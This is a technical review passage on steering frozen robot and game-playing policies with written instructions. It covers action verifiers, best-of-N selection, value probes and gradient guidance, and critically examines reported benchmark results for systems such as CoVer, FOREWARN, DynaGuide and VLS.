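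Gautam and Diddigi tested the method on grids from 8 × 8 to 25 × 25 squares, with four trained instructions and one new one. It needed about half as much training as an average based on sentence similarity alone. With a single new task, this is thin evidence. (The paper also calls the new goal "top left third" but gives it coordinates near the top right corner.)

### From a sentence to a policy in 25 seconds

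*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses no text labels and needs no further training for each new goal. Its agent first learns a large family of behaviours, then uses a written instruction to select one.

The preparation uses recordings of the agent moving about at random, with no rewards. From these, an algorithm learns a list of features φ(s) for each state s, and a family of policies π_z, where z is a list of numbers. Each π_z should be close to the best policy for the reward φ(s)·z. Given any other reward r, one can find a suitable z by linear regression, without further training:

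z = E[φ(s)·φ(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ · E[φ(s)·r(s)]

When a user types a prompt, the system does three things:

1. **Imagine.** A small video generator produces a clip of the agent's body doing what the prompt describes. It learned to reconstruct clips of the agent from their embeddings in a pre-trained video-text model, so it can also accept the embedding of a sentence, after a correction for the gap between text and video.
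2. **Project.** Imagined frames can be blurry or physically impossible. For each one, SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, finds the most similar real frame in the recordings. The search also compares the preceding frames, because a single picture doesn't show speed. Each real frame comes with the joint positions and velocities at that moment.
3. **Imitate.** The system chooses the policy that should visit the same states as the matched frames.

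The last step is simpler than it sounds. Let ρ(s) be how often a state occurs in the recordings and ρ_E(s) how often it occurs among the matched frames. The reward ρ_E(s)/ρ(s) is high for states that are typical of the imagined behaviour and otherwise rare. Sikchi and colleagues leave out the inverse matrix and get

z = E_ρ[ φ(s)·ρ_E(s)/ρ(s) ] = E_(ρ_E)[ φ(s) ]

The ρ cancels, so z is the average of the features over the matched frames. The proof applies to the logarithm of the ratio, which would require training another network for each prompt, but the shortcut worked about as well.

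An average ignores the order of the frames. This matters little for a headstand or for running, where the joint velocities show the direction of movement. It would probably matter for an instruction with stages, such as picking up a cup and then putting it in the sink.

Sikchi and colleagues tried 25 prompts on four simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a cheetah, a four-legged robot and a stick figure. The prompts included "do lunges", "bunny hop" and "handstand". These prompts have no true reward, so GPT-4o compared videos from each method with videos from a baseline policy trained on SigLIP's plain image-text score.

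| Method | Comparisons won against the baseline |
|---|---|
| RLZero | 83.2% |
| GenRL, which trains a new policy to match an imagined video | 76.8% |
| Same image-text score as the baseline, different learning algorithm | 51.2% |
| Video-text score, two learning algorithms | 40.0% and 44.8% |

With five runs per prompt, RLZero won 104 of 125 comparisons and GenRL won 96, a difference that could be due to chance. RLZero also scored higher on a numerical measure, but that measure rewards similarity to the matched frames, the same frames that RLZero imitates. RLZero is clearly faster, needing about 25 seconds per prompt, mostly for the image search, while GenRL needs three to five hours of training on a GPU.

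The prompts were new to the system, and its training included no text about these environments. But the bodies and physics were the same as in the recordings, and Sikchi and colleagues chose prompts partly by what their video generator could depict. For the stick figure, they added recordings from agents trained to walk and run, so its data did not come only from random movement.

Another version of the method skips the imagined video and uses a small network to map an embedding directly to z. On the walker, it won 65.7% of comparisons, compared with 91.4% for the full method. The network was trained on video-clip embeddings but then given text embeddings, so the gap between the two may again explain part of the drop.

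Another advantage of the imagined clip is that a person can watch it before the agent moves and spot failures. For the prompt "kick", the generator failed to produce a usable clip for the walker. A person can also inspect the matched frames, which can be wrong when SigLIP responds to the background or confuses the walker's head with its similar-looking legs. Once the frames are matched, nothing compares the agent's behaviour with the prompt. The policy still reacts to its own joints and can correct its balance, but it will keep imitating the matched frames even if they are wrong.

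## Choosing among the agent's own proposed actions

Robot policies that accept instructions often fail to follow them, and retraining a large policy is expensive. A cheaper option is to leave the policy alone, let it propose several actions, and carry out only the one that best fits the instruction. This is best-of-N selection, and it runs as a loop:

1. Sample N candidates from the frozen policy. Each is usually an action chunk, a short run of movements lasting perhaps half a second.
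2. Score each candidate against the current image and the instruction. A verifier, which is a separate model or rule, does the scoring.
3. Execute the candidate with the highest score.
4. Take a new camera image and start again.

The method doesn't need access to the policy's weights, but the policy has to produce varied actions for the same input. Many recent policies do, because they generate each action from random noise, and different noise leads to a different action.

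If each candidate has a probability p of being good, the chance that at least one of N is good is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each candidate has a probability p = 0.1 of being good, the chance of selecting a good one is 41% with five candidates and 98.5% with 40. These figures assume that the candidates are independent and that the verifier always recognises a good one. Real verifiers make mistakes, and the highest of many noisy scores is often too high by chance.

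### Why CLIP cannot rank actions

Before the robot moves, there is only one camera image, so CLIP would give every candidate action the same score. The candidates differ only in their motor commands, which CLIP cannot take as input. These commands are typically seven numbers per step: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

A chat-style VLM can read the numbers as text, but this is of limited help. In *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025), Wu, Tian and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter VLM to describe what a robot was about to do, given the current image and the planned commands written out as text. Only 37% of its descriptions were correct. A VLM trained on the same data got 82% right when a second model first predicted the outcome of the commands.

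Researchers have found three ways around the problem. They can train an encoder that produces embeddings for actions, which lets them compare an action directly with an image and a sentence. They can turn the instruction into a path drawn on the image and measure how closely each candidate action would follow it. Or they can predict the outcome of each candidate and judge the predicted outcome.

### An embedding for actions

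Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, extend CLIP's training method to actions. Their verifier, CoVer, processes the image and the instruction with frozen encoders from SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP. A trained attention layer then picks out the parts of the image that matter for the instruction and produces a single embedding. A transformer turns the robot's recent actions and the proposed chunk of actions into a second embedding. The chunk's score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings.

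Training follows CLIP, but with image-instruction pairs in place of images and recorded actions in place of captions. The other actions in each batch serve as wrong answers, which robot recordings mostly lack. Kwok and colleagues used batches of 32,768, the same size as CLIP's, and gave each recording 16 extra versions of its instruction.

Most of these wrong answers are easy to spot, though. An action from another scene with another object is more obviously wrong than reaching for the can next to the right one. CoVer had a precision of 0.765 and a recall of 0.780 even on an easy test, which was to separate recorded actions from randomly sampled ones. If the test contained equal numbers of each, CoVer was right about 77% of the time. Telling apart several proposals from one policy in the same scene is probably harder.

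The full system, CoVer-VLA, chooses the wording of the instruction as well as the action:

1. Before the robot starts, GPT-4o looks at the scene and writes eight rewordings of the instruction. This takes about 11 seconds and happens once.
2. At each decision, the policy samples five chunks for each wording, 40 in all.
3. Three separately trained copies of CoVer jointly score every chunk against the user's original instruction.
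4. The program averages the five scores for each wording and keeps the wording with the highest average.
5. The robot executes the best of that wording's five chunks.

Scoring against the original instruction matters because rewordings can change its meaning. One test instruction asked for a squash to go on a patterned cloth, and three of GPT-4o's eight rewordings replaced the cloth with a plate. Because the program averages first, it may pass over the highest-scoring chunk of the 40. This is probably sensible, since a single high score may be an error.

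### What CoVer's gains compare

The main tests used SIMPLER, a simulated benchmark for policies trained on real robot data. The base policy was π0, a VLA trained on the BridgeData V2 collection of tabletop recordings. Four of the seven tasks were familiar from that collection, and the other three added new objects and distractors, such as a red cola can beside the blue Red Bull can the robot had to pick up.

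| Policy | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 with one random rewording | 42.3% | 28.7% |
| π0 with the RoboMonkey verifier | 7.5% | 24.7% |
| π0 trained on reworded instructions | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| π0 trained on reworded instructions, with CoVer | 65.5% | 62.0% |

CoVer added 15.5 points to plain π0's score on the familiar tasks and 31.3 on the held-out ones. π0 with CoVer also beat a π0 trained on reworded instructions but used without a verifier, by 13.0 points on the familiar tasks and 12.3 on the held-out ones. This second comparison bears on the paper's title and favors the verifier. Kwok and colleagues estimate that training CoVer took about a quarter of the computation needed to train the policy on rewordings. The larger gains in the abstract, 22 and 13 points, come from adding CoVer to the policy already trained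 on rewordings.

CoVer's effect varied widely between tasks. It raised plain π0's success rate from 17% to 51% on stacking blocks and from 6% to 51% on the Red Bull can task, but left it at 48% on putting a carrot on a plate.

All of these runs used awkward instructions, such as "Strategically position the energy can on the wide platter," which an automated method had generated to expose weaknesses in robot policies. None of the tests used the plain original instructions, so part of CoVer's gain may come from compensating for bad wording. CoVer might help less when someone types "put the can on the plate."

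RoboMonkey, an earlier seven-billion-parameter verifier by some of the same researchers, made π0 perform much worse on the familiar tasks than it did with no verifier. Kwok and colleagues attribute this to two mismatches between the verifier and the policy. RoboMonkey had learned from the actions of a different policy, OpenVLA. It also scores single steps, while π0 plans whole chunks of actions, which lose their coherence when a verifier is applied step by step.

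On PolaRiS, a set of cluttered and more realistic simulated scenes, CoVer raised the average success rate of the base policy, π0.5, from 3.8% to 13.1%, and the average share of each task completed from 40.0% to 53.9%. This comparison is only with plain π0.5. Most of the gain in success came from one task, scrubbing a pan, where the success rate rose from 10.7% to 33.3%. The rate for putting food in a bowl rose from 0.7% to 5.3%, and the rate for stacking blocks on a tray rose from 0% to 0.7%, or about one success in 150 attempts.

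On a real robot arm, π0 with CoVer beat the π0 trained on reworded instructions by 30 points on one task and 60 on another. The paper's headline figure of 45 points is the average of the two. Plain π0 scored 0%, often because it didn't start moving.

Scoring the candidates takes little time compared with generating them. On an RTX 5090 graphics card, π0.5 took 56 milliseconds to produce one chunk and 445 to produce 16, and CoVer's action encoder added 8. CoVer's image and text encoders run while the policy is working, so Kwok and colleagues report a total of 453 milliseconds for 16 candidates. Their tests used 40 candidates, however. The total for 32 was 873 milliseconds, so 40 would take roughly 1.1 seconds on the same card. This delay is acceptable for a slow-moving arm, which needs a decision only once per chunk.

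### How much comes from the wording?

The table includes a random rewording as a control, to check whether any new wording would help. On average it made no difference, but it had large effects on individual tasks. Success with a tennis ball rose from 53% to 78%, while success at stacking fell from 17% to 1% when the instruction became "Put the grassy block on top of the yellow piece," so picking a wording blindly is a bad idea. Since the control used only one phrase per task, it doesn't show how well a single good phrase would have done.

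Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Grounder*, looked for such phrases directly. They used reinforcement learning to train a VLM to rewrite the instruction once, at the start of an episode, and rewarded it when a frozen policy then completed the task. The method did not select among actions. In their tests, the robot had to put an object on the board that matched a concept, such as a traffic sign or a type of weather. Average success rose from 18.3% to 40.0% for π0 and from 24.4% to 63.9% for OpenVLA. The policies could already carry out many of these tasks, but the original instructions didn't trigger the right behaviour. For example, "the tall white glass" can work better than "champagne glass".

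Some of CoVer's gain probably has the same source. A run with 40 actions sampled from the original wording would help separate the two effects, but Kwok and colleagues don't report one. They measured how far the chosen action was from the one in a held-out recording. Using CoVer to choose from 16 candidates reduced this error by 11% compared with the policy's single default action. The improvement is modest, but small errors can decide whether a grasp succeeds.

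### Scoring actions by expected success or by expert example

A verifier can also learn to estimate an action's value directly, without embedding it in a shared space with sentences. In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) trained a Q-function that takes the image, the instruction and a candidate action. They gave the last three steps of every demonstration a reward of 0 and all earlier steps −1, so a high value means that the action should lead to finishing the task quickly. Their system, V-GPS, either executes the candidate with the highest value or samples one at random, favouring those with higher values.

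One Q-function, trained on about 175,000 demonstrations from two kinds of robot, improved five frozen policies. On six real-world tasks, it raised the success rate of Octo, a small open policy, from 24% to 44%. Gains in simulation were mostly smaller, at 1 to 7 points for four of the policies and 16 for the fifth.

V-GPS mainly corrected failures of grip and timing. For example, Octo tended to drop a mushroom before it was over the cloth, and V-GPS raised its success rate on that task from 35% to 70%. In such cases the robot is already pursuing the right goal. Nakamoto and colleagues say their method handles changes such as a new table texture or height, but has limited ability to handle unseen objects and language. Their results are therefore better evidence that choosing among proposed actions can repair a skill than that it can redirect an agent.

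RoVer, a verifier by Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), scores an action by how close it probably is to what an expert would do. To train it, they added noise to an expert's action and made pairs of variants around the result, one nearer to the expert's action and one further away. The verifier learned to score the nearer variant higher and to predict which direction would move an action closer to the expert's. At deployment, RoVer samples some actions from the policy, creates more candidates by shifting them in the predicted direction, and executes whichever action scores highest.

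Dai and colleagues tested RoVer in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot gets five instructions in a row. The policies and the verifier were trained in three environments and tested in a fourth. The average number of instructions completed rose from 3.19 to 3.33 for one policy, from 3.61 to 3.84 for another and from 4.01 to 4.12 for a third. These gains slightly overstate RoVer's benefit because they are the best it achieved with any number of candidates.

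The results on a real robot were stronger. When objects were in positions absent from training, successes across three tasks rose from 14 to 22 out of 30 attempts. RoVer receives the instruction, but its training rewards resemblance to demonstrations, so it has no obvious way to handle a goal that nobody demonstrated.

### Drawing the path on the image

Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, do not train a verifier. At the start of an episode, their system, VERITAS, uses a VLM to identify the objects the instruction concerns and a detector to find them in the image. The VLM then outputs five to ten points, in pixel coordinates, for the gripper to pass through. VERITAS does not use the VLM again during the episode.

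At each decision the policy proposes several chunks, usually five. The program works out where each would take the gripper, projects this movement onto the image, and executes the chunk that stays closest to the path. The comparison takes less than a millisecond.

The score is therefore a distance in pixels, not an image-text similarity, and the instruction affects it only through the path. A person can look at the path before the robot moves, much as with RLZero's imagined video clips. But the path doesn't specify when the gripper should close, and a single camera view doesn't determine how far away the gripper should be, so the policy has to get both right without help. The path also stays fixed for the whole episode, so it becomes wrong if someone moves the cup.

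Across four SIMPLER tasks, VERITAS raised π0's success by an average of 12.6 points. On a real arm, with two policies, two tasks for each and 50 attempts per task, the average gain was 35 points. Zhang and Shah compared it with two other methods on the real robot:

- **V-GPS**, retrained on data from the same type of robot, did worse than VERITAS on all four tasks.
- **PIVOT**, in which a VLM chooses among simple ready-made movements drawn on the image, did not succeed at the tasks.

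PIVOT's failure suggests that a capable VLM helps little without a trained policy to supply good candidates. Zhang and Shah also ran RoboMonkey in simulation, but they adjusted only single steps, and they attribute most of the performance difference to this design mismatch.

The largest simulated gain was on block stacking, the hardest of the four tasks. Zhang and Shah suggest that the policy's proposals vary more when it is uncertain, which gives the verifier a wider range of actions to choose from. Success rose with the number of candidates up to about eight, then levelled off, while the computation required kept growing.

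The experiments mostly measure whether VERITAS carries out ordinary tasks more reliably. They don't change only the instruction while keeping the scene fixed. The design would suit that test well, because a new instruction should produce a new path.

### Describing what would happen

Wu and colleagues did run that kind of test with FOREWARN, a system that combines a world model with a VLM. The policy first samples 100 action plans, and a program groups them into six distinct ones. The world model predicts how the scene would change under each plan, using compressed internal states rather than pictures. The VLM, trained to interpret these states, describes each outcome in words, for example that the robot grasps the cup by its handle. It then picks a plan based on the six descriptions and the instruction.

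For each of three tasks on a real robot arm, the researchers tried one instruction from training and one new one. The scene and the policy stayed the same, but the new instruction required a different action. In the cup task, the first instruction was to serve water to a guest, which is best done by grasping the handle. The new instruction included a warning that the handle was covered in oil, so the robot should grasp the rim.

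| Verifier | Instruction | Cup | Bag of chips | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Familiar | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| FOREWARN | Familiar | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Success classifier | Familiar | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| None | New | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| FOREWARN | New | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Success classifier | New | 0% | 10% | 20% |

The success classifier received the same predicted states, but it had learned to recognise success at the original task. It matched FOREWARN on the familiar instructions but did worse than no verifier on the new ones, because it had in effect misgeneralised and kept selecting the actions that were right for the original task. FOREWARN's choices changed with the instruction, which ARP's tests never clearly showed for ARP.

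Wu and colleagues say that each figure comes from 20 attempts, but their reported error margins fit 10. With either number, the gap between FOREWARN and the classifier on new instructions is too large to be due to chance. The test did not include a new kind of task. The world model had trained on about 300 recordings of each task, including failures, and the policy could already grasp the cup in both ways. Small changes to the objects' colour and size or to the table cover reduced performance only slightly.

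FOREWARN is also slow. It takes 3.7 seconds per decision, mostly because the VLM has to describe and compare the outcomes. The world model takes only 0.1 seconds.

### A success signal inside the policy

Perhaps a separate verifier isn't always necessary. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, asked whether a policy trained only to imitate also represents how well things are going. They took 1,400 successful and failed episodes and gave every frame a target value. For a successful episode of length T, the value at step t is

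v_t = 0.99^(T−1−t)

so it rises towards 1 at the end. For a failed episode it is 0 throughout. They then fitted a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the frozen network's internal features, to predict this value.

On held-out episodes of familiar tasks, probes on π0.5 and OpenVLA explained about 75% of the variation in the target. To rule out shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step. The π0.5 probe scored the more promising frame higher in 94% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

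It is less clear that this knowledge is specific to the policy. A probe on CLIP's features explained 67% of the variation, and even a random projection explained 56%. Much of the signal seems available to any system that processes the images reasonably well, including an ordinary image-text model.

The researchers then used the probe to choose actions. At each decision, π0.5 proposed 16 chunks of actions, a simulator ran the first five actions of each, and the probe scored the resulting frame. Success at pushing a plate rose to 44.3%, from 26.7% with the policy's default actions and 33.7% with a random choice among the candidates. On a wine-rack task, success was 44.0% with the probe, 35.7% with the default actions and 36.0% with a random choice. A third task, opening a drawer, showed practically no gain.

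This can't be attributed to the probe alone, because the program also used information from the simulator. If any candidates completed the task in the simulator, the program chose only among those. Otherwise, it added the simulator's reward to the probe's score. The main comparison doesn't include a version that used the simulator's information without the probe, so the probe's contribution is unknown. A real robot also has no simulator to restore, and an episode took more than 20 times as long as with default actions.

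A more serious problem for steering with written instructions is that the probe's signal reflects whether an episode looks likely to succeed, but hardly reflects which goal the user asked for. When Zhang and colleagues kept the image and swapped the instruction, the probe preferred the correct instruction in only 53.7% of pairs, and other versions of the probe slightly favored the wrong one. On a second benchmark, the probes also failed to predict success on unseen tasks. They could therefore supplement an image-text score, but would be a poor replacement for one.

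### When choosing helps

A verifier can only add something if the candidates differ in value. Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026), in *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, measured this in video games. Their program copies the state of the game, lets the frozen agent play several continuations from it, and picks one. It then carries on from the end of the chosen continuation, so whatever happened there has really happened. They define dispersion as the gap between the best candidate's return and the average:

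Δ = max_k R_k − (1/K)·Σ_k R_k

With returns of 2, 5 and 3, the dispersion is the highest return minus the mean, or 5 − 3.33 = 1.67. Within the simulated stretch, no verifier can beat a random choice by more than this on average.

Dispersion predicted quite well where the method would help. In the medium version of Craftax, a survival game, choosing among seven continuations of 20 steps raised the return by 12.8%. In the easy version, the continuations hardly differed, and the return did not clearly improve. In the hard version, dispersion was also low, and the return fell by 3.9%.

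The quality of the verifier mattered much less. Three verifiers led to similar results: GPT-4o reading descriptions of the continuations, the agent's own value estimate, and a rule that took the highest return. Deciding when to branch was more useful. A model that predicted dispersion from the current screen kept 69% of the gain with 48% as many branching decisions.

Most of the improvement in Craftax came from keeping lucky outcomes rather than choosing better actions. With the stronger of two agents, all seven continuations began with the same action in 84.9% of decisions. They differed because the game involves chance, and the program kept the luckiest one. A robot can't do this, because after simulating a lucky grasp it has to perform the grasp in the real world, where the luck may not repeat. Gains in a simulator that allows rewinding therefore need checking before anyone expects them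 on hardware. The study also used the game's own reward instead of a written goal, so its results apply to selection in general, not to how well a score reflects written instructions.

### Actions the policy never proposes

If p is zero in the best-of-N formula, the chance of a good candidate is zero for any N. Selection therefore can't produce an action that the policy never proposes. Zhang and Shah name this as the basic limit of their method, and it applies to the other methods too. It probably explains part of why CoVer achieved so little with π0.5 at stacking blocks on PolaRiS, a task at which the policy had never succeeded on its own.

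How much this matters for a misdirected agent depends on how strongly it favors the wrong goal. Suppose a coin-game agent has run past the coin and presses "left" 2% of the time. Forty samples would include "left" at about 55% of steps, and a good verifier could turn the agent around. If the agent presses "left" once in 10,000 steps, forty samples would include it at 0.4% of steps, and the agent would keep running. The robot policies in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that almost always reached for an object's old position are closer to the second case.

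Two of the systems loosen the limit a little. CoVer-VLA rewords the instruction, which changes the actions the policy proposes, so it can find actions that another wording produces but the user's own words never would. RoVer shifts proposals a short distance towards what an expert might do, but it sets the gripper command by a vote among the original proposals. Methods such as VLS go further and apply the score while the policy is still generating the action.

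## Pushing action generation towards a higher score

A verifier can only choose among actions that the policy has already finished. Many robot policies build each action gradually out of random noise, so a score can also influence an action while the policy is generating it. In this method, called gradient guidance, a program works out at each step which small change to the half-finished action would raise the score fastest, and applies part of that change.

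### From noise to an action

To train a diffusion policy, engineers add random noise to recorded action chunks, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate a new chunk, the policy starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise the network predicts, and repeats. The network receives the camera image at every step, so the chunk suits the scene.

Flow matching, which π0.5 uses, reaches the same end by a straighter route. *Q-VGM* (2026) gives the formula. For random noise ε and a recorded chunk A, training mixes the two:

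x_τ = (1 − τ)·ε + τ·A

Here τ runs from 0, where x is pure noise, to 1, where x is the finished chunk. The network learns a velocity v, the direction in which x should move to become a plausible action. At deployment, the program moves x along v in small steps, and each step requires another pass through the network.

Suppose there are two cups on a table and the policy has learned to pick up either. In the early steps, x is mostly noise and could still become a reach for either cup. By the later steps, it is close to a reach for one of them. A small early push can therefore decide which cup the arm goes for, while the policy determines the details of the reach.

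### Adding the gradient

For a flow-matching policy, the guided velocity is

v̂ = v + λ·∇R(x_τ)

where R is the score and ∇R its gradient, the direction of change in the action that raises the score fastest. The strength λ sets how much the score counts compared with the policy. At λ = 0 the policy behaves as usual.

A diffusion policy predicts noise instead of a velocity, so the formula looks a little different. Du and Song use

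ε̂ = ε − s·√(1 − ᾱ_k)·∇d

where d is their score, s is the strength and ᾱ_k rises from about 0 to 1 as the noise disappears. The minus sign is there because the program will subtract ε̂ from the action. The square root scales the push to the amount of noise left.

The gradient is easy to work out for a simple score. Suppose a chunk consists of movements a_1 to a_H, the gripper starts at p, and the cup is at c. If the score is minus the squared distance from the cup at the end of the chunk, its gradient with respect to every movement is

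2·(c − p − Σ a_i)

This vector points towards the cup, and its length is twice the remaining distance. If the chunk would end to the left of the cup, guidance pushes every movement to the right, and the push weakens as the predicted endpoint gets closer. Scores of this kind can also be added together, as in *OmniGuide* (2026), which sums attraction to a target and repulsion from obstacles.

All of this requires a score that changes smoothly with the action. CLIP can't supply one directly because it scores images, not actions. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain such a score.

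### How strong the push should be

Ideally, guidance would sample actions from the policy's own distribution multiplied by a factor that favours high scores:

p(A | o)·exp(λ·R(A))

The score can make an unlikely action the most likely one, but an action with zero probability under the policy stays impossible, as with the probability-shifting method in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*. In an invented example, a policy grasps at a mean height of 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the score for height x is −(x − 15)², which favours 15 cm. When the score's weight λ is 0.1, the most probable height is 10.8 cm, which is well within the policy's usual range. At λ = 1 it is 13.3 cm, more than three standard deviations from the mean, where the policy would have had few demonstrations to learn from.

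Guidance only approximates this product. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (ITPS) that adding the two gradients at each step gives something closer to a sum of the two distributions. The resulting actions can fall between those the policy would take and those the score favours, where neither the demonstrations nor the goal supports them. To correct this, they repeat each denoising step several times at the same noise level, which lets the policy pull the action back to something plausible.

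In ITPS, a person sets the goal by clicking on a point, sketching a path or moving the robot's arm by hand, and the score is the distance from that point or path. Wang and colleagues counted how often the robot started the intended behaviour and how often it completed it as well.

| Task and method | Intended behaviour | Intended and completed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, best of the policy's own proposals | 33% | 33% |
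| Blocks, guidance at every step | 86% | 15% |
| Blocks, guidance in the first half only | 83% | 67% |
| Kitchen, no steering | 38% | 34% |
| Kitchen, plain guidance | 37% | 32% |
| Kitchen, guidance with repeated steps | 71% | 55% |
| Kitchen, moving the arm by hand | 89% | 30% |

With guidance at every step, the simulated arm almost always went for the correct block, but it followed a curved path that copied the user's sketch and usually failed to complete the pick or placement. Switching guidance off halfway preserved the choice of block and let the policy finish the motion in its usual way. In the real kitchen, plain guidance was too weak to help and strengthening it made the motion incoherent, but repeated steps allowed much stronger guidance.

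### Predicting what the camera will see

DynaGuide, Du and Song's system, scores an action by the image it should lead to. A separate network, the dynamics model, receives the present camera image and a candidate chunk, and predicts the features of a later image. The features come from DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. The user supplies pictures of wanted outcomes and, optionally, of unwanted ones. If ẑ is the prediction and z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of those pictures, the score is

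d = log Σ_i exp(−‖z⁺_i − ẑ‖²/σ) − log Σ_j exp(−‖z⁻_j − ẑ‖²/σ)

where σ controls how quickly the influence of a distant picture fades. (Plain distance worked better than squared distance in practice.) The sum inside the logarithm lets the nearest picture dominate. This is useful when the pictures show a cube in different places, because an average over all of them would pull the arm towards nowhere in particular.

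The gradient runs from the score back through the dynamics model to the action. During generation, the dynamics model receives half-finished actions, so Du and Song also trained it on actions with added noise. Without this training, steering worked much worse.

DynaGuide was tested in CALVIN with a policy that had learned to operate a drawer, a switch, a button and a sliding door, and to touch or move coloured cubes. Without steering, the policy picks one of these behaviours more or less at random. On the drawer, switch, button and door, DynaGuide produced the requested behaviour 70% of the time on average, 8.7 times as often as the unsteered policy. A policy trained to accept goal images did almost perfectly on the same test. But when the goal images showed the right object state with the robot somewhere else, that policy's success rate fell below 10%, and DynaGuide succeeded 5.4 times as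 often.

Du and Song also compared guidance with best-of-N selection, using the same dynamics model and score for both. They removed 99% of the examples of turning on the switch from the policy's training data. With DynaGuide, the policy still turned on the switch 40% of the time, clearly more often than with selection. With the cubes, selection did no better than the unsteered policy. Selection had only five candidates to choose from, so a larger number might have narrowed the gap, but the result is consistent with the fact that a few samples will rarely include an action the policy rarely generates.

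On a real robot arm, the base policy could put a cup on a saucer, but it picked at random when given two cups. With DynaGuide, the arm chose and placed the cup of the requested colour in 72.5% of attempts. When the requested red cup stood behind a grey one, the steered arm reached for the red cup 80% of the time, while the unsteered arm usually took the nearer grey one.

Du and Song consider reaching for a computer mouse a new behaviour. The policy had trained only on cups, but the dynamics model had also trained on 3,648 recordings of people moving mice. Although the arm still reached for the cup more often, guidance doubled the number of attempts to grasp the mouse. It changed where the gripper went but did not teach the policy how to grasp a mouse. The researchers did not expect the policy to manage the grasp, so they counted an attempt as a success.

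In principle, a sentence could replace the goal pictures. The dynamics model would predict a CLIP embedding, and the score would be the cosine similarity between that embedding and the sentence's. This might not work well, though, because CLIP's embedding is a single vector for the whole image. DINOv2 produces a similar summary vector along with features for 256 patches of the image, and Du and Song found that the summary vector had too little spatial detail to guide a robot arm.

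### A reward written as geometry

Vision-Language Steering (VLS), which appeared in February 2026, starts from a written instruction and needs no dynamics model. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *VLS*, have a VLM turn the instruction into a short program that scores the arm's planned path. The system works as follows:

1. **Find the objects.** Vision models pick out the objects that the instruction concerns, and a depth camera gives their positions. Each object becomes a few points in 3D.
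2. **Write the rewards.** The VLM splits the task into stages and writes a reward function for each. For "put the mug on the plate", one might reward bringing the gripper close to the mug, and the next bringing the mug above the plate. The functions use only operations that a program can differentiate.
3. **Spread out the candidates.** The policy starts a batch of chunks from different noise. During the early steps, a repulsive force keeps them apart so that they do not all turn into the same action.
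4. **Guide and resample.** The reward's gradient pushes every candidate. The program also redraws the batch from time to time, with each candidate's chance of being copied proportional to exp(R). A candidate with a reward of 1 is then about 2.7 times as likely to be copied as one with a reward of 0.
5. **Adjust the strength.** Guidance is meant to be strong when the arm is off course and weak when it is doing well, so that the policy handles the fine movements.
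6. **Switch stages.** Above an upper threshold, the system moves on to the next stage. Below a lower one, it reinforces the current stage. The gap between the thresholds prevents it from flickering back and forth. At a switch, the VLM interprets what has happened and picks the next reward function.

The formula for the strength is

λ_t = λ_max·sigmoid(1 − R_t/R_base)

where R_t is the reward of the latest chunk, R_base is the reward of the stage's first chunk, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The strength starts at half its maximum. If the reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, it falls to about 5% of the maximum, as intended. But the formula only behaves this way when rewards are positive. If a program returned minus the distance and the arm improved from −0.4 to −0.1, the strength would rise to 68%.

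The reward in VLS is a geometric calculation written as code. The language model interprets the instruction when it writes this code, and from then on the score depends on distances between points. VLS therefore does not compare images with text while it generates an action.

For guidance, the program gives an exact gradient for each planned movement, and it can distinguish left from right and near from far, which CLIP often can't do. Mahmoudieh and colleagues wrote rules about object positions for a similar reason. A person can also read the program before the robot moves.

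The program can only reward what its points can represent. It could reward the arm for bringing a cloth to a stain, but a few points would not show whether the stain had gone. If the vision models mark the wrong object, the guidance will lead the arm to that object.

### What VLS added on LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO-PRO is a harder version of LIBERO, changed so that a robot can't easily succeed by repeating memorised motions. Liu and colleagues used two of its changes: position changes, which move the objects but keep the instruction, and task changes, which keep the scene familiar but change what the robot is told to do. Task changes therefore test directly whether a new instruction redirects the robot. The table compares results for π0.5, fine-tuned on LIBERO and then frozen, with and without VLS. Each figure for a single group of tasks comes from 200 episodes.

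| Group of tasks | Task changes, π0.5 | Task changes, with VLS | Position changes, π0.5 | Position changes, with VLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 12.0% | 33.5% | 29.0% | 38.0% |
| Spatial | 48.5% | 54.0% | 41.0% | 42.0% |
| Long | 21.5% | 25.5% | 11.0% | 15.5% |
| Object | 10.5% | 41.0% | 16.0% | 45.0% |
| Average | 23.13% | 38.50% | 24.25% | 35.13% |

Overall, VLS raised π0.5's success rate from 23.69% to 36.81%. More than half of this gain came from the Object group, where the robot has to put a named item in a basket. A reward based on distance to an object suits this task well. The long, multi-step tasks gained only about 4 points.

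Another version of π0.5 scored 10.75% overall without steering and 0.75% on the task changes, so the choice between the two trained versions made about as much difference as adding VLS.

### CALVIN and the Franka arm

In CALVIN, Liu and colleagues steered a diffusion policy and compared VLS with DynaGuide and ITPS on the same policy. VLS succeeded 94% of the time with the cubes and 87% with the drawer, switch, button and door. These rates are 7.4 and 9.6 times those of the unsteered policy, which works out at roughly 13% and 9%. Compared with the earlier steering methods, the lead was 15 to 25 percentage points. (The headline figure of a 31% improvement on CALVIN doesn't come with a clear comparator.)

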